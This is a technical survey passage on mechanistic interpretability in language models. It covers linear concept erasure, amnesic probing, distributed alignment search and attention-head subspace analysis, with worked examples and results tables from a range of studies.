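Suppose class A has the points (2,1) and (0,−1), and class B has (0,1) and (−2,−1). The class averages are (1,0) and (−1,0), and μ is zero. For the point (2,1), the calculation goes as follows:

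1. Whitening turns (2,1) into about (1.34, 0.45).
2. In the whitened space, the classes differ along the direction (0.89, −0.45). The part of the point along this direction is (0.89, −0.45).
3. Undoing the whitening turns this part into (1,0).
4. Subtracting it from the original point leaves (1,1).

The same steps send (0,1) to (1,1) and the other two points to (−1,−1), so the two classes are now identical. An orthogonal projection would also make the classes identical by setting the first coordinate to zero, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1. LEACE changes the points less because the two coordinates are correlated, so it can keep the part of the first that the second predicts.

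Both methods remove the horizontal line, but the orthogonal projection keeps the vertical line, while LEACE keeps the line through (1,1). LEACE therefore produces a direct sum whose blocks need not be perpendicular, and the block it keeps depends on the data used for fitting.

### What erasure does not remove

The guarantee is that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, including the usual training loss for classifiers. It doesn't cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose that after erasure class A has the values −2 and 2 along some direction, and class B has −1 and 1. Both classes average zero, but squaring the values gives 4 for class A and 1 for class B, which separates them perfectly. A feed-forward layer could compute something similar, so the erased information may still be available to the model.

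*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking examples when its average is the same in both classes. For instance, if class A has the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and class B has the values −1, −1, −1 and 3, both averages are zero, but the rule "positive means A" is right 75% of the time.

The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender might be undetectable across a set of biographies but still detectable among the nurses. Erasure can remove information about other properties that correlate with the target. If most plural subjects in the data are animals, erasing grammatical number may remove some information about animals. The SPLINCE method, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, reduces this problem by preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label.

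### Does the model use what a probe can find?

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues compared how well a probe can predict a property with how much the model's performance drops when the property is removed. They used INLP to remove properties from the final layer of BERT-base and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. They left the words visible in the input, so the unmodified model predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

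Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe detected a property and how much removing it affected word prediction, though six is a small sample. Probes found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. For the names of people, places and organisations, probe accuracy was 94%, and removal lowered word-prediction accuracy to 83%.

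They also used two controls. In one, they removed the same number of random directions. In the other, they gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer, to check that the labels could repair the damage. To erase grammatical relations such as subject and object, INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and word prediction accuracy fell to 7%. Removing random directions lowered it to 12%, so much of the drop could have come from removing so many dimensions.

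Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on three of the properties. The table gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly after each removal.

| Property removed | INLP | Random directions, same number as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
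| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so its results are no evidence that BERT uses them. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and removing that many random directions left accuracy near 94%. With these methods, removing any of the three properties did more damage than removing random directions, but the effects were much smaller than the original study suggested. Removing broad part of speech mainly hurt predictions of function words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" dropped by 68 percentage points, while accuracy on verbs did not change.

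*LEACE* extends the test to left-to-right models by erasing part of speech at every layer, starting with the first and refitting the eraser at each layer to account for earlier erasures. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 2023, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older eraser that also equalises the class averages raised it to 3.24, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what else the eraser removes. Even LEACE probably removed more than part of speech in some models, since it raised the loss of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achievable from word frequencies alone.

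### Measuring overlap in current models

If two properties each have a subspace, their principal angles describe how the subspaces are placed. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. A common summary is the average squared cosine:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) / k

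where k is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have angles of 0° and 90°, so their overlap is 0.5. A researcher who reported only the smallest angle would get 0°, the same as for identical planes.

Low overlap is easy to find by chance. The expected overlap of two random nine-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.002. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic concepts in language models, therefore compares the smallest angle between each pair of concept subspaces with the smallest angles between 1,000 random pairs of the same dimensions. It also requires a margin of 10° to count two concepts as overlapping.

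By this standard, the overlaps are more informative than the separations. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) finds that probe subspaces for different areas of meaning in Llama3-8B are largely disjoint, except that those for space and order overlap. The other pairs may be disjoint only because the stream has many dimensions. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) applies the same measure to subspaces for model behaviours. It also checks that the subspaces stay stable when the data are resampled, because a low overlap between two badly estimated subspaces would be weak evidence that they are separate.

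Perpendicular subspaces can also carry the same information. If every activation lies on the line through the origin and (1,1), each coordinate predicts the other exactly, even though the axes are perpendicular. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) therefore reports a second measure, centred kernel alignment, which compares how the two projections arrange the same examples. Residual streams vary much more in some directions than in others, so this kind of correlation matters in practice.

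*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) finds that syntax and meaning are partly separable. It averages the vectors of sentences that share a structure or a meaning, then subtracts these averages from the vectors of individual sentences. Meaning is clearest in the middle layers, while syntax remains visible over a wider range of layers. Removing syntax affects measures of meaning more than removing meaning affects measures of syntax.

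In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) report a clearer division. They train a change of coordinates that puts syntax in one block, meaning in another and everything else in a third. The training data pair each sentence with a paraphrase and with sentences that have the same grammar but different words. However, the blocks are disjoint by construction. For language models, they test whether each block places the right sentences close together, which does not show that the model uses the blocks separately. They also average the activations over all tokens, and the model never computes with that average. They do report removal experiments for small recurrent networks, where deleting one task's block harmed that task more than another.

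Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether separate representations allow separate control. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each probe predicted its own concept well and the others at chance. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and most of those directions tracked a single concept.

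Mueller and colleagues then strongly amplified the direction that best matched each concept and measured the effect on all four concepts in the final layer. With a standard autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the average selectivity was about 0.25, meaning that the unintended effects added up to roughly four times the intended one. That total covers many values of the other concepts, so each side effect may have been small. Yet the effect of amplifying two directions together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, which the researchers take as a sign that the directions act in disjoint subspaces. Two directions can therefore each change several concepts without interacting. The test used artificial sentences and very strong amplification, and gentler changes might be more selective.

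### Which criteria these methods can meet

Of the five questions about a functional unit, probing answers the first well, since with a suitable control task it can establish that the information is present. Erasure does not answer the second. After LEACE, no linear probe can find the property in what remains, but this holds for any set of labels, even random ones, and LEACE never removes more than k − 1 dimensions for k classes. Its success is therefore no evidence that the model itself confined the property to a small block.

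Amnesic probing gives partial evidence about whether the model uses the information. If removing a block does much more damage than a random control, the model depends on something in that block. The drop in accuracy doesn't show what the block does, but a patch can test for a specific change in the output. Some methods train the subspace on the results of such patches.

The evidence that a block keeps its role across inputs depends on the test data, and the syntax probes did poorly when the sentences changed. Neither probing nor erasure examines the weights, so neither can show whether the layers keep the block separate from the rest of the residual stream.

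## Searching for the subspace of a causal variable

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a researcher's hypothesis about an intermediate value that the model computes. It then trains a subspace of the residual stream so that swapping the subspace's contents between two inputs has the effect that changing this value should have. Unlike probing, DAS therefore takes into account whether the model uses the subspace.

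### The procedure

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method. It works as follows:

1. Write a small program that solves the task and has a named intermediate variable. This program is called a causal model, because it specifies how the output changes if someone changes the variable.
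2. Build pairs of inputs, each with a base and a donor. For each pair, run the program on the base, but set the variable to the value it has for the donor. The program's output is the prediction for that pair.
3. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k. Start with a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors, so that they span a k-dimensional block.
4. Patch the block from the donor into the base.
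5. Adjust R to make the predicted output more likely, and repeat over many pairs. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
6. Calculate the interchange-intervention accuracy (the share of successful patches), preferably on pairs left out of training.

With P = RRᵀ, the patching formula from the first section becomes

h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_d − Rᵀh_b)

where h_b is the base's activation and h_d is the donor's. The training loss for one pair is

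loss = −log p(y* | base input, h)

where y* is the program's prediction and p is the probability that the patched model gives it. In the original version, R is a full rotation and the patch swaps k of the rotated coordinates. A program with several variables gets a separate group of coordinates for each, and the coordinates left over keep their base values. The definition allows any invertible map in place of the rotation, but non-linear maps raise problems of their own.

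Geiger and colleagues use a network with two neurons to explain why the rotation matters. The network computes "p and q". Its neurons hold the two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) rotated by 20°, and it outputs "true" if the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8. The neurons hold (−0.34, 0.94) for the base input (false, true) and (0.60, 1.28) for the donor input (true, true).

The variable p has its own one-dimensional block, but the block doesn't line up with a neuron. If the first neuron carried p, copying its value from the donor would change the output to "true". Instead, the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output remains "false". If we undo the rotation first, the two vectors become (0,1) and (1,1), and copying the donor's first coordinate gives (1,1). Rotating this forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

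### Two algorithms, one swap

Patches can distinguish between algorithms that give the same answer on every ordinary input. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The model might add the first two numbers and then the third, or start with the last two, but its answers would be the same either way.

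Take 2 + 3 + 4 as the base and 6 + 1 + 3 as the donor. Without a patch, the model answers 9 and 10. After a patch, the answer to the base depends on what the block holds:

| Contents of the block | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|
| First number | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| Sum of the first and second | (6 + 1) + 4 = 11 |
| Sum of the second and third | 2 + (1 + 3) = 6 |
| Sum of the first and third | (6 + 3) + 3 = 12 |
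| Sum of all three | 10 |

Pîslar and colleagues trained a 256-dimensional block for each hypothesis at each layer, using the residual stream at all the tokens together. Up to layer 4, they could find an accurate block for each of the three numbers. By layer 11, only the total had one. In the layers between, the hypotheses about single numbers and pairs were only partly accurate. Of the pairs, the sum of the first two numbers fitted best. The researchers suggest this is because the model can use the first number when it processes the second, but can't use the third, which comes later.

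The hypothesis that the block holds the total had perfect accuracy at every layer, even the early ones, where the model had not yet added any of the numbers. A block that holds the three numbers separately also passes this test, because swapping all three swaps their total. So high accuracy doesn't show that the model has already computed the variable.

Geiger and colleagues found another example in BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, as in "taxi" and "car". A block of 256 dimensions reached 100% accuracy for whether the first word implies the second. They then trained a second rotation inside this block to look for the words themselves, and a smaller block reached 98% accuracy for the identity of a word. Evidently, the original block stored the two words and later layers computed the relation between them.

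The same check gave the opposite result in a small feed-forward network that Geiger and colleagues trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. The network had a block for whether the first pair was equal, but a search inside that block for the identity of the first object did no better than chance, so the block held the relation but not the objects.

### Comparison with neurons and other directions

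In the first layer of that network, DAS found blocks for the two equalities with an accuracy of 88% to 100%, depending on their size. A search through groups of individual neurons reached 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. Chance was about 50%. These figures come from the pairs used for training, so they may overstate DAS's advantage, since it has far more freedom to fit the data.

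Two benchmarks compare a wider range of methods. RAVEL, which Huang, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a patch can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, patching the country from Tokyo into Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan, but the model should still answer that people there speak French. On Llama-2-7B, a version of DAS trained to meet both requirements did best, followed by ordinary DAS, which did better than principal components and sparse autoencoders.

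The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, also found that DAS was best at locating causal variables. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons. DAS has an advantage in both benchmarks because it is trained on the kind of patch that the benchmarks score, whereas principal components and sparse autoencoders are fitted to activations without labels. In these benchmarks, neither method's directions reliably lined up with the variables researchers chose to test, but those directions may still have a function.

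### Choosing the layer, token and size

Researchers usually repeat the search over many layers and positions. They can narrow the search by first patching the whole residual stream at each token separately to see where this changes the model's answer.

The size k is harder to choose. A block that is too small can't carry the variable, and one that is too large also carries other information. Intervening on a block with as many dimensions as the stream replaces the entire activation. High accuracy is therefore more informative when k is small. Testing every size would require over a thousand searches for a 1,024-dimensional activation.

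Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced, learns the size together with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1:

m_i = σ((i − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − i)/β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The boundaries b₁ and b₂ mark where the block starts and ends, and β controls how sharp they are. The patched coordinate is (1 − m_i) times the base value plus m_i times the donor value.

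With boundaries at 0 and 10 and a β of 2, coordinate 5 has a weight of 0.85 and coordinate 12 has a weight of 0.27. Because the weights change gradually, training can move the boundaries in small steps. β shrinks during training, and at 0.1 the two weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, which gives an ordinary block. If the search finds no role for the variable, the block can shrink to nothing.

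### An early result on price tags

Wu and colleagues tested Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The prompt asked the model to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They compared four programs that solve the task and measured a baseline for each by patching with a random rotation.

| Variable in the program | Highest accuracy | Random rotation |
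|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% | About 50% |
| That, and whether it is below the upper price | 86% | About 50% |
| The midpoint of the two prices | 70% | About 60% |
| The pair of prices | 72% | About 60% |

The first two programs fit much better, and they are compatible because the first leaves the upper price to a later step. In successful searches, each variable occupied roughly 200 to 400 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions (5% to 10%).

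The low scores for the other two programs are less conclusive. The search covered seven layers and only the tokens from the amount onwards. The two prices appear earlier in the prompt, so Alpaca could have stored the pair at those tokens, where the search would have missed it. The reported scores are also the highest across all the layers and positions searched, from the best of three training runs.

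The best evidence for the comparison with the lower price is that its block worked on new inputs. Wu and colleagues found the block by training on one fixed pair of prices, then tested it on another, and accuracy stayed at about 95%. For the program with both comparisons, accuracy was 83% when they added irrelevant text to the prompt and 83% when the model had to answer "True" or "False".

The researchers ran the same search on a model with random weights, which can't do the task. Some blocks reached 69% accuracy, slightly above the 66% from always guessing the most common answer, but they fell to 0% on new inputs. A search over rotations can find a block that changes the output even when the model has learned nothing, and a successful patch can be misleading in trained models too.

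### Months, weekdays and ordinary sums

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations, so the model might find the answer by moving around that circle, or it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

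The researchers first located the calculation by training separate blocks for the starting month, the number of months to add (the offset) and the resulting month. They did the same for weekdays, hours and plain addition, where the start and offset are the two numbers being added. Each search used 3,584 pairs for training and 512 for testing, all built from prompts that the model answers correctly. The table shows the accuracy at the last token of the prompt in layer 18, with k in brackets. The blocks for the start and offset come from just before the feed-forward layer, and those for the result from just after it.

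| Task | Start | Offset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% (8) | 97.5% (8) | 85.2% (8) |
| Weekdays | 98.7% (8) | 98.5% (8) | 98.3% (8) |
| Hours | 94.0% (16) | 95.6% (14) | 94.3% (16) |
| Addition | 61.7% (16) | 63.8% (15) | 96.6% (16) |

After the feed-forward layer, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests the layer combines the start and offset into the result. The low scores for the two numbers in plain addition are an exception, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has already partly merged the numbers. The researchers chose k by accuracy on the test pairs, so the figures are probably slightly too high.

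These blocks don't distinguish between the two algorithms, because both predict the same month, so Feucht and colleagues patched between tasks. "One month after August" and "thirteen months after August" both lead to September, but the sums are 9 and 21. When the block from prompts like these was patched into a plain addition prompt, the same month with different sums gave different numbers. If the block held only the month, the outputs should have been the same. The patched model answered with the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14.

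Patching also worked in the other direction. For example, moving the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer February. With such patches, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks, and for months it was about as accurate as the unpatched model.

Further tests support the same account. Probes could find the circle of months at the token for the starting month, but not reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had computed the sum. At layer 18, the sum appeared on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4 and 14 share a position on the circle with period 10, but not on the circles with longer periods. Earlier work had found similar features in other models. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025)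 found that removing the dimensions that represent numbers in this way did roughly as much damage as removing the whole layer.

Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons in the layer-18 feed-forward layer, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output weights point strongly into the block for the sum. Removing them lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that each handle one period, and different groups write in perpendicular directions. This is some evidence of separate blocks in the weights, but only for what a few neurons write at one layer.

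The results for weekdays are less tidy. Patches gave sensible answers only if Monday counted as 5, a numbering the researchers chose after seeing the model's outputs. In a second experiment, they moved the activation to a chosen position on the circles, and counting Saturday as 0 worked best. They have no good explanation for either numbering. The second experiment also required changes ten times the normal size, which they take as a sign that these features may not fully determine the answer.

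*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) trains a rotation for each of two networks so that a block from one can replace a block in the other. In experiments on small recurrent networks, Grant found that the way a network encodes numbers can depend on the task it learned.

### Rules picked up from examples in the prompt

A model can often infer a rule from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Two studies have used methods other than DAS to look for a subspace that carries the inferred rule.

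In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-instruct five examples of adding a fixed number between 1 and 30, then a new number to apply the rule to. For each rule, they averaged each attention head's output over many prompts. They then looked for a small set of heads whose averages would make the model follow the rule when added to the residual stream of a prompt without examples.

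Three of the model's 1,024 heads were enough for the model to answer correctly 79% of the time, compared with 87% when the prompt included the examples. Replacing these heads' outputs with an average over all the rules cut accuracy on normal five-example prompts from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to three other heads barely changed accuracy.

Hu and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce each head's 128-dimensional output to six dimensions, and accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%. They then split the six dimensions into four that encode the last digit of the number to be added, through waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and two that encode its rough size. They report that keeping only one of these parts preserves the information assigned to it, and that removing the part destroys that information. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 match those Feucht and colleagues found in a related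 model. The longer periods of 25 and 50 are less certain, because a wave with a period of 50 can't complete a cycle when the numbers stop at 30.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation and a new query, and estimated a 73-dimensional subspace at layer 30 from the directions in which activations vary together with the target outputs. Then they patched from prompts with consistent examples into prompts with scrambled ones.

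| Part of the stream patched | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

With consistent examples and no patch, accuracy was 66.0%. In another test, patching the subspace from a different relation switched the model's answer to that relation in 58.8% of cases. Patching random subspaces of the same size did so in 2.3% of cases, no more often than without a patch, so the effect doesn't come from the size of the edit.

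These results show that a small subspace controls the answer, but they don't establish that it holds the rule. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. In the main experiment the donor and base had the same query, so copying the answer would work as well as copying the rule. Using different queries would show which was copied. For example, if the donor prompt is about the capital of France and the base prompt mentions Japan, copying the rule should produce "Tokyo", while copying the answer should produce "Paris".

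### What a partial score means

Many searches end with an accuracy well above chance but far below 100%. Part of the shortfall can come from the model's own mistakes, so Feucht and colleagues used only prompts the model answers correctly. The accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because the two price-tag programs scored about 70% but a random rotation scored about 60%. An intermediate score can also come from a block that works perfectly on some pairs of inputs and fails on others.

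In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied a version of GPT-2 small trained on a logic task. The correct answer is "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. They searched for a block holding the final answer and found one at one position in layer 7, with an accuracy of about 78%.

To see where it failed, they linked two inputs whenever patching between them gave the predicted output in both directions. They then looked for a large group of inputs with at least 98% of the possible links present. For almost all inputs in this group, "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C. For most of the remaining inputs, "A and B" was true. The block seemed to carry C rather than the full answer.

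Suppose the block carries C alone. If C is true in the donor, the answer is "true" whatever A and B are, so the patch always succeeds. If C is false, the patch succeeds only when "A and B" has the same value in both inputs. "A and B" is true a quarter of the time, so this happens with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Each case occurs half the time, so the expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured. Within each group, all the patches should succeed.

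Li and colleagues also used the pattern of failures to improve the hypothesis. They added "A and B" to the program as a separate variable, and DAS found an almost perfect block for it at a later position. They found A in the same way, starting from another partly accurate block at an earlier position.

Pîslar and colleagues deal with partial accuracy by combining several programs. In the middle layers of their addition model, no single pair of numbers accounted for every input, so they assigned different programs to different inputs and left some unexplained. When they required higher accuracy, they could explain fewer inputs, but at every level of accuracy the combination explained more inputs than any single program.

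Sorting inputs by whether the patches worked will make almost any hypothesis look better on the same inputs. Li and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to predict which group a new input belongs to. In the logic task, the truth values of A, B and C were enough to predict the group of inputs outside the original sample, so the division reflected a real difference in how the model handled the groups.

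## Reading subspaces from the weights of attention heads

DAS requires a hypothesis about the model's algorithm and many pairs of prompts to train on. Another option is to start from the weights of an attention head, which determine the directions of the residual stream that the head can read and write on any input. A researcher can compute these directions without running the model, and can also check whether a later head can read what an earlier head writes.

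### What a head reads and writes

In a stream of width d, a head of width m has m × d query, key and value matrices (W_Q, W_K and W_V) and a d × m output matrix (W_O). In GPT-2 small, d is 768 and m is 64.

When a head attends to a token with stream vector y, it adds a multiple of W_O W_V y to the stream at the current token. Whatever y is, the result lies in the subspace spanned by the columns of W_O, which is the head's write subspace. The head takes content from the subspace spanned by the rows of W_V, and any part of y perpendicular to that subspace has no effect on what the head writes.

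The query and key matrices determine where the head attends. Up to a constant factor, the score for attending from a token with vector x to a token with vector y is

score = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y

The head therefore has two more read subspaces, one spanned by the rows of W_Q (for the current token) and one spanned by the rows of W_K (for the token it may attend to).

Researchers usually analyse the products W_O W_V (the OV matrix) and W_QᵀW_K (the QK matrix), because the separate matrices are partly arbitrary. If we multiply W_V by an invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse, the head behaves exactly as before.

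Singular value decomposition rewrites such a product as a sum of m pieces:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s_m u_m v_mᵀ

The vectors u₁ to u_m are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are v₁ to v_m. The singular values s₁ to s_m run from largest to smallest. In an OV matrix, piece i takes the input's component along v_i, multiplies it by s_i and writes the result along u_i. In a QK matrix, piece i adds s_i(x·u_i)(v_i·y) to the attention score. Each piece is a one-dimensional channel, and the singular values rank the channels by how much they amplify their input.

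### Checking whether two heads connect

Suppose the stream has three dimensions. Head A writes along (1,0,0) with a singular value of 3 and along (0,1,0) with a singular value of 1. A later head, B, reads from (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), with a singular value of 1 for each. If A's input contains one unit of each direction A reads, A writes (3,1,0), and B reads only the component of size 1 along (0,1,0).

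The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures this connection from the weights:

composition = ‖W_B W_A‖ / (‖W_B‖ ‖W_A‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. In the example, the score is 1/(√2 × √10), or about 0.22. Taken separately, A's stronger piece scores 0 and its weaker piece scores 1/√2, or about 0.71. The score for the whole head is low because most of A's output is in directions that B does not read.

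*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) ignores the singular values and compares only the subspaces. Its measure, divided by m, is the overlap from the section on probes. The overlap between A's write plane and B's read plane is 0.5, which means little by itself because any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line, so they overlap by at least 0.5. The expected overlap between random subspaces is m/d, which is 0.083 for heads in GPT-2 small.

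Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the measures on a task for which earlier research had identified the heads involved. GPT-2 small has to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked whether the top pairs contained the 36 heads (out of 144) with known roles. On a combined measure of precision and recall, the subspace overlap got 0.40 and the composition score 0.27, compared with roughly 0.25 for a random ranking. The advantage came from connections to queries and keys. For connections to values, the overlap got only 0.29, less than three other similarity measures.

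### Channels in GPT-2 small

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used the same task to look for channels inside individual heads. A "mover" head copies the name it attends to, and several earlier "inhibition" heads reduce its attention to the repeated name. Composition scores for whole heads did not reliably distinguish interacting pairs from random pairs, but separate scores for the 64 pieces did. One piece of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) had a score with the mover head five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's pieces. Merullo and colleagues also found a two-dimensional channel into the inhibition heads from a head that detects repeated words, but no clear channel in their example of a connection through keys.

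They tested the channels by setting one singular value to zero and running the edited model. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the best-connected piece of a single inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, though for one of the four heads it had little effect. When they instead kept only the best-connected piece in each inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to about 0.3. It fell to 0.04 when they kept only the piece with the largest singular value in each head.

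The channels carry a position in the list of names. Replacing a head's output with a vector along its channel suppressed either the first or the second name, depending on the vector's sign, regardless of which name was repeated. Patching the channels between prompts gave the predicted answer in 35% of cases, compared with 45% for a direction that other researchers had trained for this task.

Merullo and colleagues then built a list-recall task. Each prompt names 3 to 20 objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. They varied the strengths of three inhibition channels over a grid of values. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to different positions in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, which may help explain why the model does poorly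 on long lists.

Setting the channels to the region for the correct object raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The researchers used the answer's position to choose the region, so the improvement shows that the channels influence which object the model picks, but not that the model could find the right setting by itself. Larger models also become less accurate as the lists grow, though more slowly, and the study did not establish whether they use the same mechanism.

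### Subspaces for meaning and for spelling

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, combined the weights of many heads in Llama-2-7b. They started from two groups of heads identified in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025). Concept induction heads copy the meaning of earlier text, and token induction heads copy its exact tokens. For each group, they added up the OV matrices of the top 80 heads:

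L = Σ W_O W_V

Multiplying a stream vector by L gives the sum of what these heads would write if they all attended to that vector. The researchers call the two matrices the concept lens and the token lens.

They tested the lenses with word arithmetic. If differences in meaning correspond to consistent directions, the vector for "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" should be closer to "Beijing" than to any other word in the task. This worked 80% of the time with the concept lens, compared with 47% for the unmodified stream vectors. On capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers when prompted with five examples. The token lens was better for changes of spelling, where "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" should give "dancing". Either lens could turn singular nouns into plurals, but only the token lens worked for verb forms such as "search" and "searches".

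Part of the improvement might come from applying any set of head weights, so Feucht and colleagues also tested the sum of all the OV matrices in the model. The specialised lenses performed better than this sum on most tasks, but not on forming adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

Each lens is the sum of 80 heads' OV matrices. Each matrix has a rank of at most 128, but the sum has the full rank of 4,096, so neither lens removes any direction completely, as a strict projection onto a subspace would. Accuracy held up when the researchers kept only the top 256 singular directions of each lens, which suggests that the useful part is much smaller than the stream. The construction doesn't force the concept and token subspaces to be perpendicular, and the researchers did not measure their overlap. They also did the arithmetic outside the model, so the results show how the vectors are arranged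 but not that the model performs these sums.

### Several functions in one head

A head with 64 channels can do more than one job. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposes the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, along with the input and output matrices of its feed-forward layers, into singular directions. It gives each direction a coefficient between 0 and 1, then trains these coefficients to reproduce the model's predictions on a task with as few directions as possible.

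The experiments used the indirect-object task, a pronoun task and a greater-than task. In the pronoun task, the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". In the greater-than task, it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with two digits that make the second year later than the first.

| Task | Directions kept | Same answer as full model | Accuracy (full model) |
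|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 77% | 70% (79%) |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 86% | 75% (77%) |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 33% | Not reported |

The low agreement on the greater-than task is hard to interpret, because many different years are correct.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, which earlier work had described simply as a mover head. One QK direction responds strongly to the first token of the prompt. Another gives positive scores to names and negative scores to actions such as "went" and "gave", and a third picks out names, usually more strongly at their first mention. The researchers assigned these roles from scores on the task's prompts, and they acknowledge that this does not establish what each direction causes the model to do.

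The pronoun task provides causal evidence. Several OV directions in the later layers write towards "he" or "she", and their strengths depend on the person in the prompt. Replacing these strengths with the averages from prompts about the other gender changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Also doubling the singular values raised the figures to 100% and 67%, and at five times the normal size both were 100%. The paper's claim that these directions can flip the pronoun with perfect accuracy therefore depends on amplifying them.

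### Large singular values and actual use

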